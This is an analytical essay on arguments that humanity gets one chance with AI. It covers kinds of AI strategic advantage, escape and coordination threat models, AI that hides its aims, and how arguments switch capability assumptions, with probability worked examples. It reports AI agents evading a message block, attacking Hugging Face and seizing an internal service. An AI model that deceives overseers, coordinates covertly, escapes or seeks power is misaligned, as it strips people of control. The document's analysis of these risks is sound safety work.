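### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and only one belongs to a single system. Most people who talk about a first critical try have that kind in mind, where one AI could defeat everybody. His definitions imply a good deal about how capable each system must be, though they don't specify it.

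| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Capability it needs | What must happen for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from any other | Extreme, unless the agent already controls a great deal | That agent tries to take over |
| Coordination | Several agents acting together | Enough in total to beat people and any AI still helping them, plus a way to coordinate | All the agents needed for the plan join it and coordinate |
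| Short-term correlation | Several agents that seek power at about the same time, without a joint plan | Enough for each to do damage that people can't repair before the next one acts | All those agents choose to seek power within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents that seek power over a long period, without a joint plan | Enough for each to hold on to what it gains while others add to the damage | All those agents seek power at some time in that period, and people fail to undo it |

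Many running copies of a model can hold a unilateral advantage together. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they all work towards the same result in the world, so Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of cooperating copies could be one agent. Two systems from different companies are separate agents even if their goals happen to match.

He thinks people could prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one agent. That means spreading power widely and continually improving defences. Prevention becomes much harder if one agent starts far ahead, or can gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself.

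Preventing AIs from gaining an advantage by coordinating is harder, because the defences against one AI will probably include others. A company might need a superintelligent system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and a country might need an AI-run army to resist another country's. If only systems B, C and D stop system A from taking over, the four could probably take over together. People could reduce this danger by relying more on software whose behaviour they can verify, AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and defences that require far fewer resources than attacks.

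They could also stop the systems from communicating, which Carlsmith considers a neglected defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman. But in July 2026, after OpenAI blocked the ways its agents had been exchanging messages, the agents soon found a new one.

Yudkowsky thinks that cutting off messages between superintelligences would completely fail to stop them from cooperating. In his example, an AI that wants to make paperclips checks designs by an AI that wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approved its designs, and the checker could verify that commitment by reasoning about how the designer works. This argument requires extreme capability, and Yudkowsky says that human-level minds could not make such a deal. Less capable systems would have to exchange ordinary messages, which people might intercept, or be similar enough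 to guess what the others would do.

Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation the hardest of the four to avoid, because isolating AI systems from each other does not prevent it. A war or a natural disaster could give many AI systems a better chance of gaining power at the same moment. One system's rebellion could also set off others, as in a bank run, where depositors withdraw their money because others are doing it and the bank can fail without anyone having planned it. The other systems might expect people to inspect them more closely after the first rebellion, or want a share of the power if it succeeds.

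If the same systems seek power over a longer period, people have time to deal with each one. Suppose one agent escapes from a laboratory and spreads across servers in one country, and another agent later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may regain full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may not if it comes only a few days after.

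The average number of agents at large is the rate at which they escape multiplied by the average time it takes to remove one. If one escapes every month and removal takes two weeks, the average is about 0.5. If removal takes six months, the average is six, and these agents might then hinder the removal of others. A long-term correlation therefore doesn't require any single agent to be very capable, but it does require people to keep failing for years. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that here the AI systems are seeking power.

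Some groups of people already have this kind of advantage. In most countries, for example, the army could overthrow the government if enough soldiers joined in. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our comfort with such groups depends on their good intentions and how much on other things. Soldiers have families, need their pay and can't be sure who else would join a coup. AI systems may have no families or pay to lose, and copies of one model might predict one another's decisions far better than soldiers can.

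The claim that there will be a critical attempt is therefore stronger than it looks to someone who pictures only a single unstoppable AI. Carlsmith mostly has superintelligent agents in mind, but his definitions also cover systems of ordinary ability that together run the armies and power stations. If people keep giving AI more power, they will probably reach a point where they depend on its choices. They could still delay or avoid that point by withholding access, especially to weapons.

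### Why the lessons might not carry over

A critical attempt doesn't by itself mean that people will be unprepared for it, but Yudkowsky has several further reasons to expect that they will be. One is that developers can't train an AI to be safe by letting it try to kill people and correcting it when it succeeds. They have to train it in conditions where it can't kill people, and hope the training still works in conditions where it can.

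Yudkowsky also expects greater intelligence to give an AI new options and new ways of thinking, which may create new problems or bring back ones that developers thought they had fixed. One such problem is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Without other information, he guesses that this deception appears about as early as the average problem, which would mean that around half of the problems appear later.

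We can't tell from that guess whether the later problems will appear before AI can take over. Deception appeared in models that were nowhere near able to take over, which leaves more time for the other problems to appear too. However, some may appear only once an AI has a real chance of taking over, which would be too late.

Yudkowsky's third reason is that a rapid gain in ability could break many safeguards at once. Evolution shaped people to have children, and for tens of thousands of years their growing intelligence didn't interfere much with that. Then they quickly developed modern technology, including contraception. This is a single example, and evolution can't run tests or foresee problems as developers can. But developers would also struggle if a model improved so much between two tests that a dozen things went wrong together.

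### What made rehearsing the moon landing useful

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which he says worked because people first practised in similar conditions where less was at stake. In May 1969, astronauts on Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. Shortly before Apollo 11, flight controllers wrongly called off a simulated landing because of an unfamiliar computer alarm. They then worked out which alarms were safe to ignore. When similar alarms appeared during the real descent in July, they knew the astronauts could continue.

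That rehearsal was informative because the physics was the same over the Moon as in the simulation, the computer behaved the same way, and nothing being tested was trying to mislead NASA. NASA could also change a few conditions at a time, first orbiting the Moon, then descending most of the way, and finally landing.

Adler prefers the comparison with landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate real conditions in tests. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown and switched off the engines too soon. Engineers had tested the legs and the software but missed how the two would interact. NASA learned from the loss and landed two rovers in 2004, but people would not get a second chance after an AI takeover.

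A theory can also pass a huge number of tests and then fail under new conditions. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which would send a spacecraft astray at close to the speed of light. The early signs of this failure were tiny, such as a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Newton's mechanics was good enough for Apollo, whose spacecraft stayed below 0.004% of the speed of light. Earlier successes are therefore a good guide if the new conditions are close to the old ones in the ways that matter, but nobody yet knows which ways matter for AI.

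*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* extends this worry to whether researchers can tell if they are helping at all when they can test only stand-ins for the real problem. Medicine has a similar difficulty, since about nine in ten drugs that reach human trials fail despite promising results in animals and test tubes. Those early tests are still much better than none, but researchers know how reliable the tests are only because thousands of drugs have gone on to human trials. Nobody has such a record for AI that could take over.

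### The mock dictator and the real mayor

Soares compares alignment testing to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are considering giving your colleague Bob absolute power over your country, and you test him first by making him the pretend dictator of your town. If he behaves well, that is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople could have beaten him up or refused him the job. Once he commands the army, he can intimidate parliament and control the next election, which he could never do before.

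Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, replies that the comparison leaves out the years in between. AI systems already do real work, and each generation does more of it. Bob would first be the actual mayor of a town, then govern a province, and only much later run the country. There would also be many Bobs, and to take everyone by surprise at the end, they would all have had to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes in everything else.

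Barak thinks it very unlikely that humanity will have only one chance to get AI right. He expects failures to grow in size, and thinks developers can study and correct them before the next generation of models. He isn't confident that they will, and says that humanity could have many chances and miss them all. He also accepts that if AI were built into most of our infrastructure and every model turned malicious at once, the damage could include human extinction. He therefore grants that AI might one day have something like a short-term correlation advantage, and mainly disagrees with Soares about whether people will be ready for it.

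Yudkowsky answers that proceeding in small steps doesn't remove the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. He is right that people must eventually, for the first time, give an AI power they couldn't take back. An AI with less power may behave well only because people could still stop it, and no amount of good behavior under those conditions rules that out.

Barak is right that the size of the last step matters. Suppose one candidate in ten would become a tyrant. If a term as governor exposes 80% of the would-be tyrants, only about 2% of the candidates who pass are dangerous. If the would-be tyrants are patient and the term exposes only 10% of them, about 9% of those who pass are dangerous, barely better than the 10% from choosing at random. Real responsibility probably exposes more of them than a week of pretending, because they have more to gain by abusing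 it.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Barak's expectation, but the agents had no chance of taking over, so it couldn't show how an AI with such a chance would behave.

Greenblatt, replying to Barak, described a case in which learning from each generation of AI would fail. Suppose every misaligned AI above a certain level of ability can reliably hide its aims, and AI can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study misalignment only in systems too weak to hide it, and would have to apply their findings to far more capable ones. At the rate METR measured in late 2026, the length of tasks AI can do grows about tenfold in a year. If the two levels were a year apart, researchers would have learned from systems that could do tasks only a tenth as long as those that systems capable of takeover could do.

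The claim that lessons won't carry over therefore depends on a jump in ability between generations, a change in behaviour once the AI could win, or deception good enough to make the evidence unreliable. Any of these could happen with AI well short of extreme capability, but each needs its own argument. For example, deception could defeat Barak's approach even if progress were smooth, and a jump could make even an honest system unpredictable.

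### Practising for the real thing

Developers could try to make a weaker AI believe it has a chance to take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object in the supplement that an AI foolish enough to believe this differs from one that has found a real opportunity and understands it in detail. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, hopes researchers might avoid part of this problem by altering what the AI represents internally instead of faking its surroundings. They could also measure how well it tells real situations from fake ones in tests where nothing is at stake. He still doesn't think anyone should count on the method.

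A more modest approach is to practise predicting how AI will behave in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could do its work better by pressing a button for extra computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, and they want to know whether it will still avoid pressing it when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and then test how the AI behaves with them. If it never presses the button in those tests, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

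This works because one team's fans are much like another's, but being able to take over the world may not be much like any situation an AI has met before. The test also assumes that the AI isn't trying to mislead its developers. Researchers in few other sciences have to worry about being misled by what they study.

Developers can at least avoid making an AI more capable and giving it more power at the same time. Carlsmith imagines giving a kind and honest person the chance to kill you and take your money. If you first gave that person a drug that greatly increased their intelligence, their behaviour would be much harder to predict. He therefore recommends making an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly, and only then giving it more power. NASA approached the Moon in a similar way. However, a very capable AI might find dangerous options in almost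 any setting.

He also rejects the idea that people must align a modestly capable AI so well that it stays safe while turning itself into a vastly superior one. They can train it not to start improving itself without permission, just as you might trust someone to refuse the drug even if you wouldn't trust them after they took it. Each generation then only has to be safe enough to help with the next.

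In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that, even if AI does most of the research, this works only if people have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. If it takes four months to learn how to make a new generation safe, and companies build a new one every two months, then after a year they will have built six generations and learned how to make three of them safe.

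## How to spot an argument that changes its capability assumption

Arguments about AI risk, including the argument that people get only one chance, often depend on what "superintelligence" means. It can mean an AI that outdoes every expert or one that could defeat all of humanity, and an argument that switches between the two meanings can look sound when it isn't.

To check whether an argument changes its capability assumption, a reader can start by marking every phrase that refers to capability. "Superhuman" and "smarter than us" are obvious, but "could", "powerful enough" and "sufficiently advanced" are easier to miss. The reader can then replace them all with one explicit level and reread the argument, first with bounded superiority throughout and then with extreme capability throughout. If there is no version in which every premise is credible and the conclusion follows, the argument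 changes its capability assumption.

For example, someone might argue that AI has overtaken the best mathematicians, that people can't control something smarter than they are, and that people therefore can't control AI. No single meaning of "smarter" makes both premises credible. If it means better than experts in some fields, AI has already reached that level, but people can often still control it, as they did when they cut off and shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it means too capable for anyone to stop, people couldn't control such an AI, but surpassing mathematicians doesn't show that one exists.

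An argument that fails at both extremes of capability may still work at a level in between. For example, if an AI had a 30% chance of defeating humanity, the argument would support a frightening conclusion, though not a certain one. Any statement of the capability level should also describe the defenders, since the same AI might defeat one society and lose to another. An author may have defended a missing step elsewhere, so it is worth checking before concluding that the argument changes its capability assumption. Even if an argument is bad, its conclusion can be true.

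### Four common slides

Writers often move from evidence that AI is skilled in some fields to a claim about all fields. According to Peter Wildeford's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the first step of the book's argument is that chess and Go programs went far beyond human level, and that AI will surpass people at more and more things "until eventually it becomes superhuman at everything". Harms (2025), a MIRI researcher, reproduces this summary with approval in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book.

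Chess and Go programs can play themselves endlessly, and the result of every game is clear. Their success is good evidence about other tasks with a clear score, but much weaker evidence about organising a coup. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where no machine can do better than a careful person. An argument that AI could take over doesn't need AI to surpass people at everything, and it would be stronger if it were based on evidence about the specific skills a takeover requires.

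An argument can also shift from comparing an AI with one person to comparing it with everybody. Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Gary Marcus's reconstruction of the book's argument, in which an AI "smarter than any human" tries to eliminate humanity and there is "nothing that humans can do to stop this threat" except not building the AI. The first phrase compares the AI with individuals and the second with all of humanity. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project wasn't finished in an afternoon even though the famously brilliant John von Neumann joined it. An AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann wouldn't have made it that quick either.

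Sometimes, however, beating the best individual is enough. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, the first AI to solve it has outdone all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. A takeover is more like the Manhattan Project, because it requires a huge amount of many kinds of work. Mowshowitz rewords Marcus's version to cover only a "sufficiently superintelligent" AI. This removes the change in assumption, but "sufficiently" doesn't specify how capable the AI must be.

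Other arguments start with a loss of power and end with extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. But its explanation of how misaligned AI might cause extinction ends with a superintelligence that would make it "virtually impossible for humans to regain control". That describes a lasting takeover, after which people's survival would depend mainly on the AI's goals, so the argument needs another premise about those goals. Bales's distinction between power over people and power to achieve things shows a similar gap.

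In the fourth slide, a writer dismisses an objection by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Marcus thinks an AI's first attack might fail and people could then fight back. Mowshowitz replies that the AI would predict people's reactions and choose the path "most likely to work". But that path may still be unlikely to work, just as a chess engine that starts without a queen can lose even if it plays the best available moves. The reply succeeds only if the AI is so capable that at least one of its options is very likely to work.

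Mowshowitz's second reply doesn't depend on the AI's ability. He doubts that companies would turn off their data centres at the first sign of trouble, even if no AI tried to prevent it. OpenAI's behaviour supports him. In July 2026, the company resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

### Auditing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*IABIED Book Review* quotes in full the book's central claim, which is conditional: if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The book argues that developers grow AI models instead of designing them, so they can't reliably choose the models' goals. It concludes that a superintelligence grown this way would have goals that conflict with human survival, seek power to achieve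 them, and defeat humanity.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security publication Lawfare, quotes the book describing superintelligence both as "smarter than humanity collectively" and as exceeding "every human at almost every mental task". An AI could meet the second description without meeting the first, so the argument has to be read with each description in turn. The table adds the book's prediction that companies will build such an AI, though the conditional claim doesn't depend on it.

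| Step | If it outdoes every individual at almost every mental task | If nobody could reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build it | Plausible within years, though late-2026 models are still uneven | Needs an argument that weaker AI leads to it |
| Its goals would conflict with human survival | Present models provide some evidence | Present models provide weaker evidence, because the AI is less like them |
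| It would win | Depends on how many copies there are, what they control and who resists | Very likely, almost by definition |
| Everyone would die | Needs a victory first, and then depends on its goals | Depends mainly on its goals |

Harms defends the book by saying the "it" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world", so the whole argument assumes extreme capability. Mowshowitz likewise says the book's argument is about what happens if superintelligence arrives and doesn't depend on when or how suddenly it does. In an earlier *Book Review*, he specifies current techniques and something like present conditions, and says he would only add "probably" before "dies".

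This works as a defence of the central claim, and it keeps the same capability assumption throughout. Readers can see that the assumption is very strong. They can then dispute whether such an AI would be misaligned or would kill everyone, but those are disagreements about whether the premises are true.

But the defence also narrows the claim. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, replied in the comments on Harms's reply that a superintelligence able to take over can of course take over, but that not every misaligned superintelligence is necessarily able to. She calls taking over the world "a two-place function", because it depends on the world as well as on the AI. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in such scenarios would probably require many slow experiments. A company that builds an AI better than any expert may therefore not have built "it", and anyone who assumes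 otherwise has changed the capability assumption.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that greater intelligence would bring victory by comparing humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But the modern army would win because of its weapons and the industry that supplies them, and its soldiers are no cleverer than the cavalrymen. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would have superior intelligence but no army. The comparison fits only an AI that has already used its intelligence to acquire weapons.

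Harms's other defence concerns the book's story about an AI called Sable, which takes over without first improving itself into a vast superintelligence. Harms says this was deliberate, to show that the book's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But if a less capable AI is enough, the story has to show how that AI would win.

Kraus finds that Sable wins partly because people are extraordinarily careless. Its developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Some of this carelessness looked more believable after OpenAI's executives continued tests in 2026 despite employees' warnings that nobody was monitoring them properly. But Hugging Face realised within days that its attacker was an AI. Sable can also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that ability is a poor sign that an AI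 is capable of takeover, since a real AI helped prove it in November 2026 without taking over. The story makes it plausible that an AI like Sable could win in a careless world, but doesn't show that it would nearly always win.

Much of the dispute between Collier and the book's defenders is about whether its case depends on a sudden jump in capability. Collier thinks the book's certainty requires a large jump between the dangerous AI and earlier ones, and Mowshowitz says Will MacAskill also thinks the book relies on one. Harms and Mowshowitz deny this. One commenter compared Sable's technical advances to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

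Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. The conditional claim about an unstoppable AI doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, but a jump would support the prediction that companies will build one. If AI went almost directly from matching experts to being unstoppable, evidence that companies will build AI that matches experts would also be evidence that they will build unstoppable AI. If progress is gradual, AI could outdo experts for a long time and still be unable to defeat humanity.

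MacAskill's suggestion that AI systems might be risk-averse, and so prefer a salary to a takeover attempt, applies to that period. It gives little reason to expect the same preference from an AI that is nearly certain to win, because a takeover attempt would then involve little risk.

Collier also accuses the book of using evidence selectively. It cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as evidence that AI minds turn out strange. But it gives little weight to ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users by September 2025 and was very rarely so openly hostile. Harms replies that researchers have not solved alignment even for current models, and that the book treats present work as insufficient rather than useless.

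It can be reasonable to give bad results from weak AI more weight than good ones, because an alignment method that fails on weak AI may also fail on strong AI, while success on weak AI guarantees little. But some failures happen because a model is too weak to understand what people want, and greater capability could fix those. Anyone who uses Sydney as evidence about superintelligence therefore has to show that its behaviour had a cause that would persist in more capable AI.

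The clearest risk of moving from the limited claim to an unlimited one is in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves out the conditions. Another review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is fairly sympathetic to the claim when it is limited to techniques like today's, but objects to "equivocating between the caveated and uncaveated versions". A reader could get from the limited claim to the title by assuming that people will develop superintelligence in a world much like the present one. But by then they might have better alignment methods and much better defences. The book can argue that they won't have these, but the limited claim doesn't establish that.

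### Grace's outline of the basic case

In August 2022, Grace outlined the usual case for existential risk in order to criticise it. She divides it into three claims: that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, that the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that such systems, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future. In a footnote, she defines "superhuman" as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human".

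At that level, the third part is doubtful. Grace thinks that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If the outline assumes extreme capability throughout, the third part is almost true by definition, but the outline then has to show that someone will build systems that powerful.

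The outline does offer ways to get there. AI might improve itself in an intelligence explosion, minds only slightly better than ours might discover highly destructive ideas, or AI systems might gradually accumulate power and resources. Evidence could therefore fill the gaps in the outline, and the argument changes its capability assumption only if someone relies on the definition of "superhuman" alone.

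Grace doubts that gradual accumulation would be easy, because the money AI earns would go to its owners. The number of AI workers is a bigger worry than it was in 2022, since the world's chips can now do as much work as hundreds of millions of people, at least on short tasks that AI is already good at. This makes it easier to believe that a large group of somewhat superhuman systems could be dangerous if they cooperate.

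She also suggests replacing "superhuman AI" with "corporation" and checking whether the argument still seems to work. Large companies can do things far beyond any individual, seek power and pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet people don't generally expect them to end humanity. Someone might answer that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, or that companies can't copy themselves in minutes. These are good answers, but they add premises the outline left out, so the conclusion no longer depends only on AI being more capable than any individual.

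Her conclusion is moderate. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Testing sceptical arguments

Reassuring arguments can also change their capability assumption. Mueller is right that no AI could be omnipotent, but a sceptic who concludes from this that there is no serious risk has assumed that only an omnipotent AI could do serious harm.

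The argument that "present systems can't do it" often starts with a premise about today's AI and ends with a conclusion about future AI. If the conclusion is also about today's AI, the argument may be sound, but it doesn't apply to the systems of 2030. If the premise is instead about future systems, nobody has tested it. A sceptic can repair the argument with evidence that progress will stall or that some necessary ability will remain out of reach. METR's measurements currently make a general stall hard to defend, though a case about a particular ability could still succeed.

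Grace doubts that intelligence reliably brings power, because elephants don't rule gnats and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. These examples count against the idea that any advantage in intelligence leads to domination, but they are much less reassuring about an AI that is further ahead of people than any human genius, works much faster and can run as a million copies.

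Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that sceptics often make in the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. This argument can't change its capability assumption because it isn't about capability, but for the same reason it can't show that extinction is unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence of distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

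A second argument holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, malicious or, as one critic put it, prone to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". If so, correcting those weaknesses would be enough, and there would be little need to study takeover by superintelligence. The evidence concerns current and near-future AI, but the conclusion covers all AI. To justify that change in assumed capability, someone would have to show that more capable systems would also need human mistakes to do harm.

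Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can study both problems. They add that if every disaster counts as human weakness, including the decision to build a dangerous AI, the argument becomes trivially true. Neither reply assumes extreme capability. They do say that humanity would probably get only one chance with superintelligence, but they make this conditional on superintelligence posing an existential risk.

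The third argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them.

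Noticing a problem and switching off the computers is a plausible plan against AI with a limited advantage, although OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find evidence that its own agents were involved. The plan would fail by definition against AI with extreme capability, so Schmidt's remark doesn't address worries about that kind of AI. Richards's point applies even to a brilliant AI, because it would still need electricity, but only until robots can do the necessary work.

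Swoboda and colleagues assume extreme capability when they reject the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. They infer from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that it is "likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance", break into military networks and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. Some of these abilities require less capability than others. AI agents can already break into computer networks, but running power stations and chip factories without people would also require machines, which superior intelligence doesn't supply by itself.

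This assumption is fair in a reply to sceptics who grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence exists. But it doesn't show that the checkpoints are useless against the less capable AI that would probably come first. For example, refusing to give AI control of weapons might prevent a takeover by systems that could use weapons but couldn't seize them.

Swoboda and colleagues' argument about the checkpoint before superintelligence doesn't require extreme capability. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a machine that could doom humanity is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may not recognise when they are about to build one, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that competing companies may not agree to stop. Their evidence is that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Anthropic and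 OpenAI have since paused parts of their work for a few weeks, which makes the evidence less one-sided, but neither company has agreed to stop short of superintelligence.

### When an argument may change levels

An argument can start with bounded superiority and end with extreme capability if it shows how the first leads to the second. It could show that companies will run enough copies of an ordinary system, or that people will give it enough control, for that to happen. The most discussed route is for AI to take over AI research. Harms points out that the book's claim about what an unstoppable AI would do doesn't depend on such an intelligence explosion, but the possibility of one is a main reason to expect an unstoppable AI soon.

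To connect the two levels, an argument from automated research has to establish four things:

1. AI can do most of the work of improving AI.
2. Each improvement speeds up later ones enough to matter.
3. The gains include the abilities an AI would need against people who also have AI.
4. Nobody stops the process before AI becomes unstoppable.

The first of these already has a good deal of support. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October 2026. They still needed people for the rest, and choosing which research to do may be harder to automate than doing it.

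For the second, showing that a feedback loop exists isn't enough. Grace points out that technology has long helped people to improve technology without causing an explosion, and that such loops can run at very different speeds. Suppose AI's ability doubles in *T* months, and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

T(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

or simply *nT* if *k* is exactly 1. Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, all ten take about four and a half years. If every doubling takes a year, they take ten years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, they take 26 years. AI is helping to improve AI in all three cases, but people would have far more time to prepare in the last.

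METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier is consistent with a loop that is speeding up. But the finding covers only one company and easily measured tasks, and it can't show how long the acceleration will last. Researchers also have to wait for experiments and new chips, which could slow the loop even if AI does all the thinking.

The third requirement has less evidence. An AI that gets better at writing software may not get equally good at deceiving governments or organising a war, and its opponents could be improving too. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, so that trials turn out much as before. If companies sell their AI's work, as she expects, everyone benefits from it, and a hostile AI gains little advantage over its opponents.

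Faster progress could upset this balance, because a lead of a few months would become a much larger lead in ability. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does now, a developer six months ahead of everyone else leads by a factor of about three. If ability doubled every month, the same six months would amount to a factor of 64. Defenders who could have coped with the smaller gap might be helpless against the larger one, especially if the leading company kept its best models to itself and those models turned against it.

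Whether people would stop the process depends partly on how much of it they can see. They control the computers and can halt research if they notice the danger while the AI is still weak enough to obey them or lose to them. A 26-year loop would give governments many chances to do this. In the four-and-a-half-year case, the last three doublings together take about six months, less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

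## Working out a probability for each conclusion

If an argument changes its capability assumption midway, any probability that comes out of it will be wrong too. To see how wrong, choose a period, such as the next 20 years, and sort the possible futures by the most capable AI that exists in that time. The chance of an outcome is then

P(outcome) = Σ P(level) × P(outcome | level)

Σ means "add up over all the levels" and the vertical bar means "given". Each term in the sum is the chance that AI reaches a particular level and no further, multiplied by the chance of the outcome if it does.

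The words "and no further" keep the levels from overlapping. AI with extreme capability will almost certainly have had bounded superiority first, so without those words we would count some futures twice. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Highest level AI reaches | Chance of this level | Chance of extinction at this level | Chance of permanent disempowerment at this level, extinction included |
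|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded superiority | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Extreme capability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The chance of extinction is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.066, or 6.6%. The chance of permanent disempowerment is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18, or 18%. Since the second figure includes the first, there is an 11.4% chance that people survive but never regain power.

About nine-tenths of the extinction risk comes from futures with extreme capability. The share is two-thirds for permanent disempowerment, because AI with a limited advantage can do more to cause disempowerment than extinction.

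The bottom row has to cover everything that happens in those futures, including disasters that strike while AI is still at the bounded level. If a disaster stops AI from ever advancing past that level, that future belongs in the middle row.

### What a change of level does to the total

Suppose someone says there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass people and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. Both numbers agree with the table, but the 90% covers AI with any real advantage and the 20% applies only to AI that nobody can stop. Multiplying them gives 0.18 in place of 0.066, which is about 2.7 times too high. (It is a coincidence that this equals the correct figure for disempowerment.)

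The error grows as extreme capability becomes less likely. If the chance of bounded superiority were 0.8 and the chance of extreme capability 0.1, the correct probability of extinction would be 0.028. The same mistake would still give 0.18, more than six times the correct figure.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by counting only the bounded case. That gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, one-eleventh of the correct total. A sceptic who stops after finding that the AI now in sight could hardly kill everybody has in effect set the chance of extreme capability to zero. Even a 5% chance would add 0.01 to the total, more than the sceptic's entire figure.

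Both mistakes matter less for permanent disempowerment, because its probability differs less between the two capability levels. Using the extreme-case figure throughout would double the total from 0.18 to 0.36, and counting only the bounded case would cut it to 0.06.

Evidence of faster AI progress would also raise the chance of extinction by a larger proportion than the chance of permanent disempowerment. If such evidence swapped the chances of the two upper capability levels, so that extreme capability had a chance of 0.6, the chance of extinction would nearly double to 0.123, and the chance of permanent disempowerment would rise by half to 0.27.

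### What the published figures measure

Someone who believed the numbers in the table could report a p(doom) of 7% or 18%, depending on what "doom" means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that the word's meaning varies, but still puts eleven people's figures in a single list, from Yann LeCun's "less than 0.01%" to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The list comes straight after a survey result that the paper calls "extinction risk". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* presents a similar list as the risk of extinction, although the Wikipedia article it relies on defines p(doom) as the chance of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20% in the first list and 50% in the second.

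In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, which is clearer than most estimates because it specifies both the outcome and the timeframe. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he said his worry is "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps making itself better. So nearly all of his 10% presumably comes from futures with superintelligence. In that case, he must put the chance of extinction given superintelligence above 10% too, and above 20% if he thinks superintelligence has only an even chance of arriving within the decade.

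Hinton told the BBC in the same month that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but that he also thought nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. In October he gave the Guardian a figure of 10–20% for the next few decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. The two statements are compatible if at least half of the risk falls in the first ten years, but Hinton may not have meant them that exactly. He told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the danger is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

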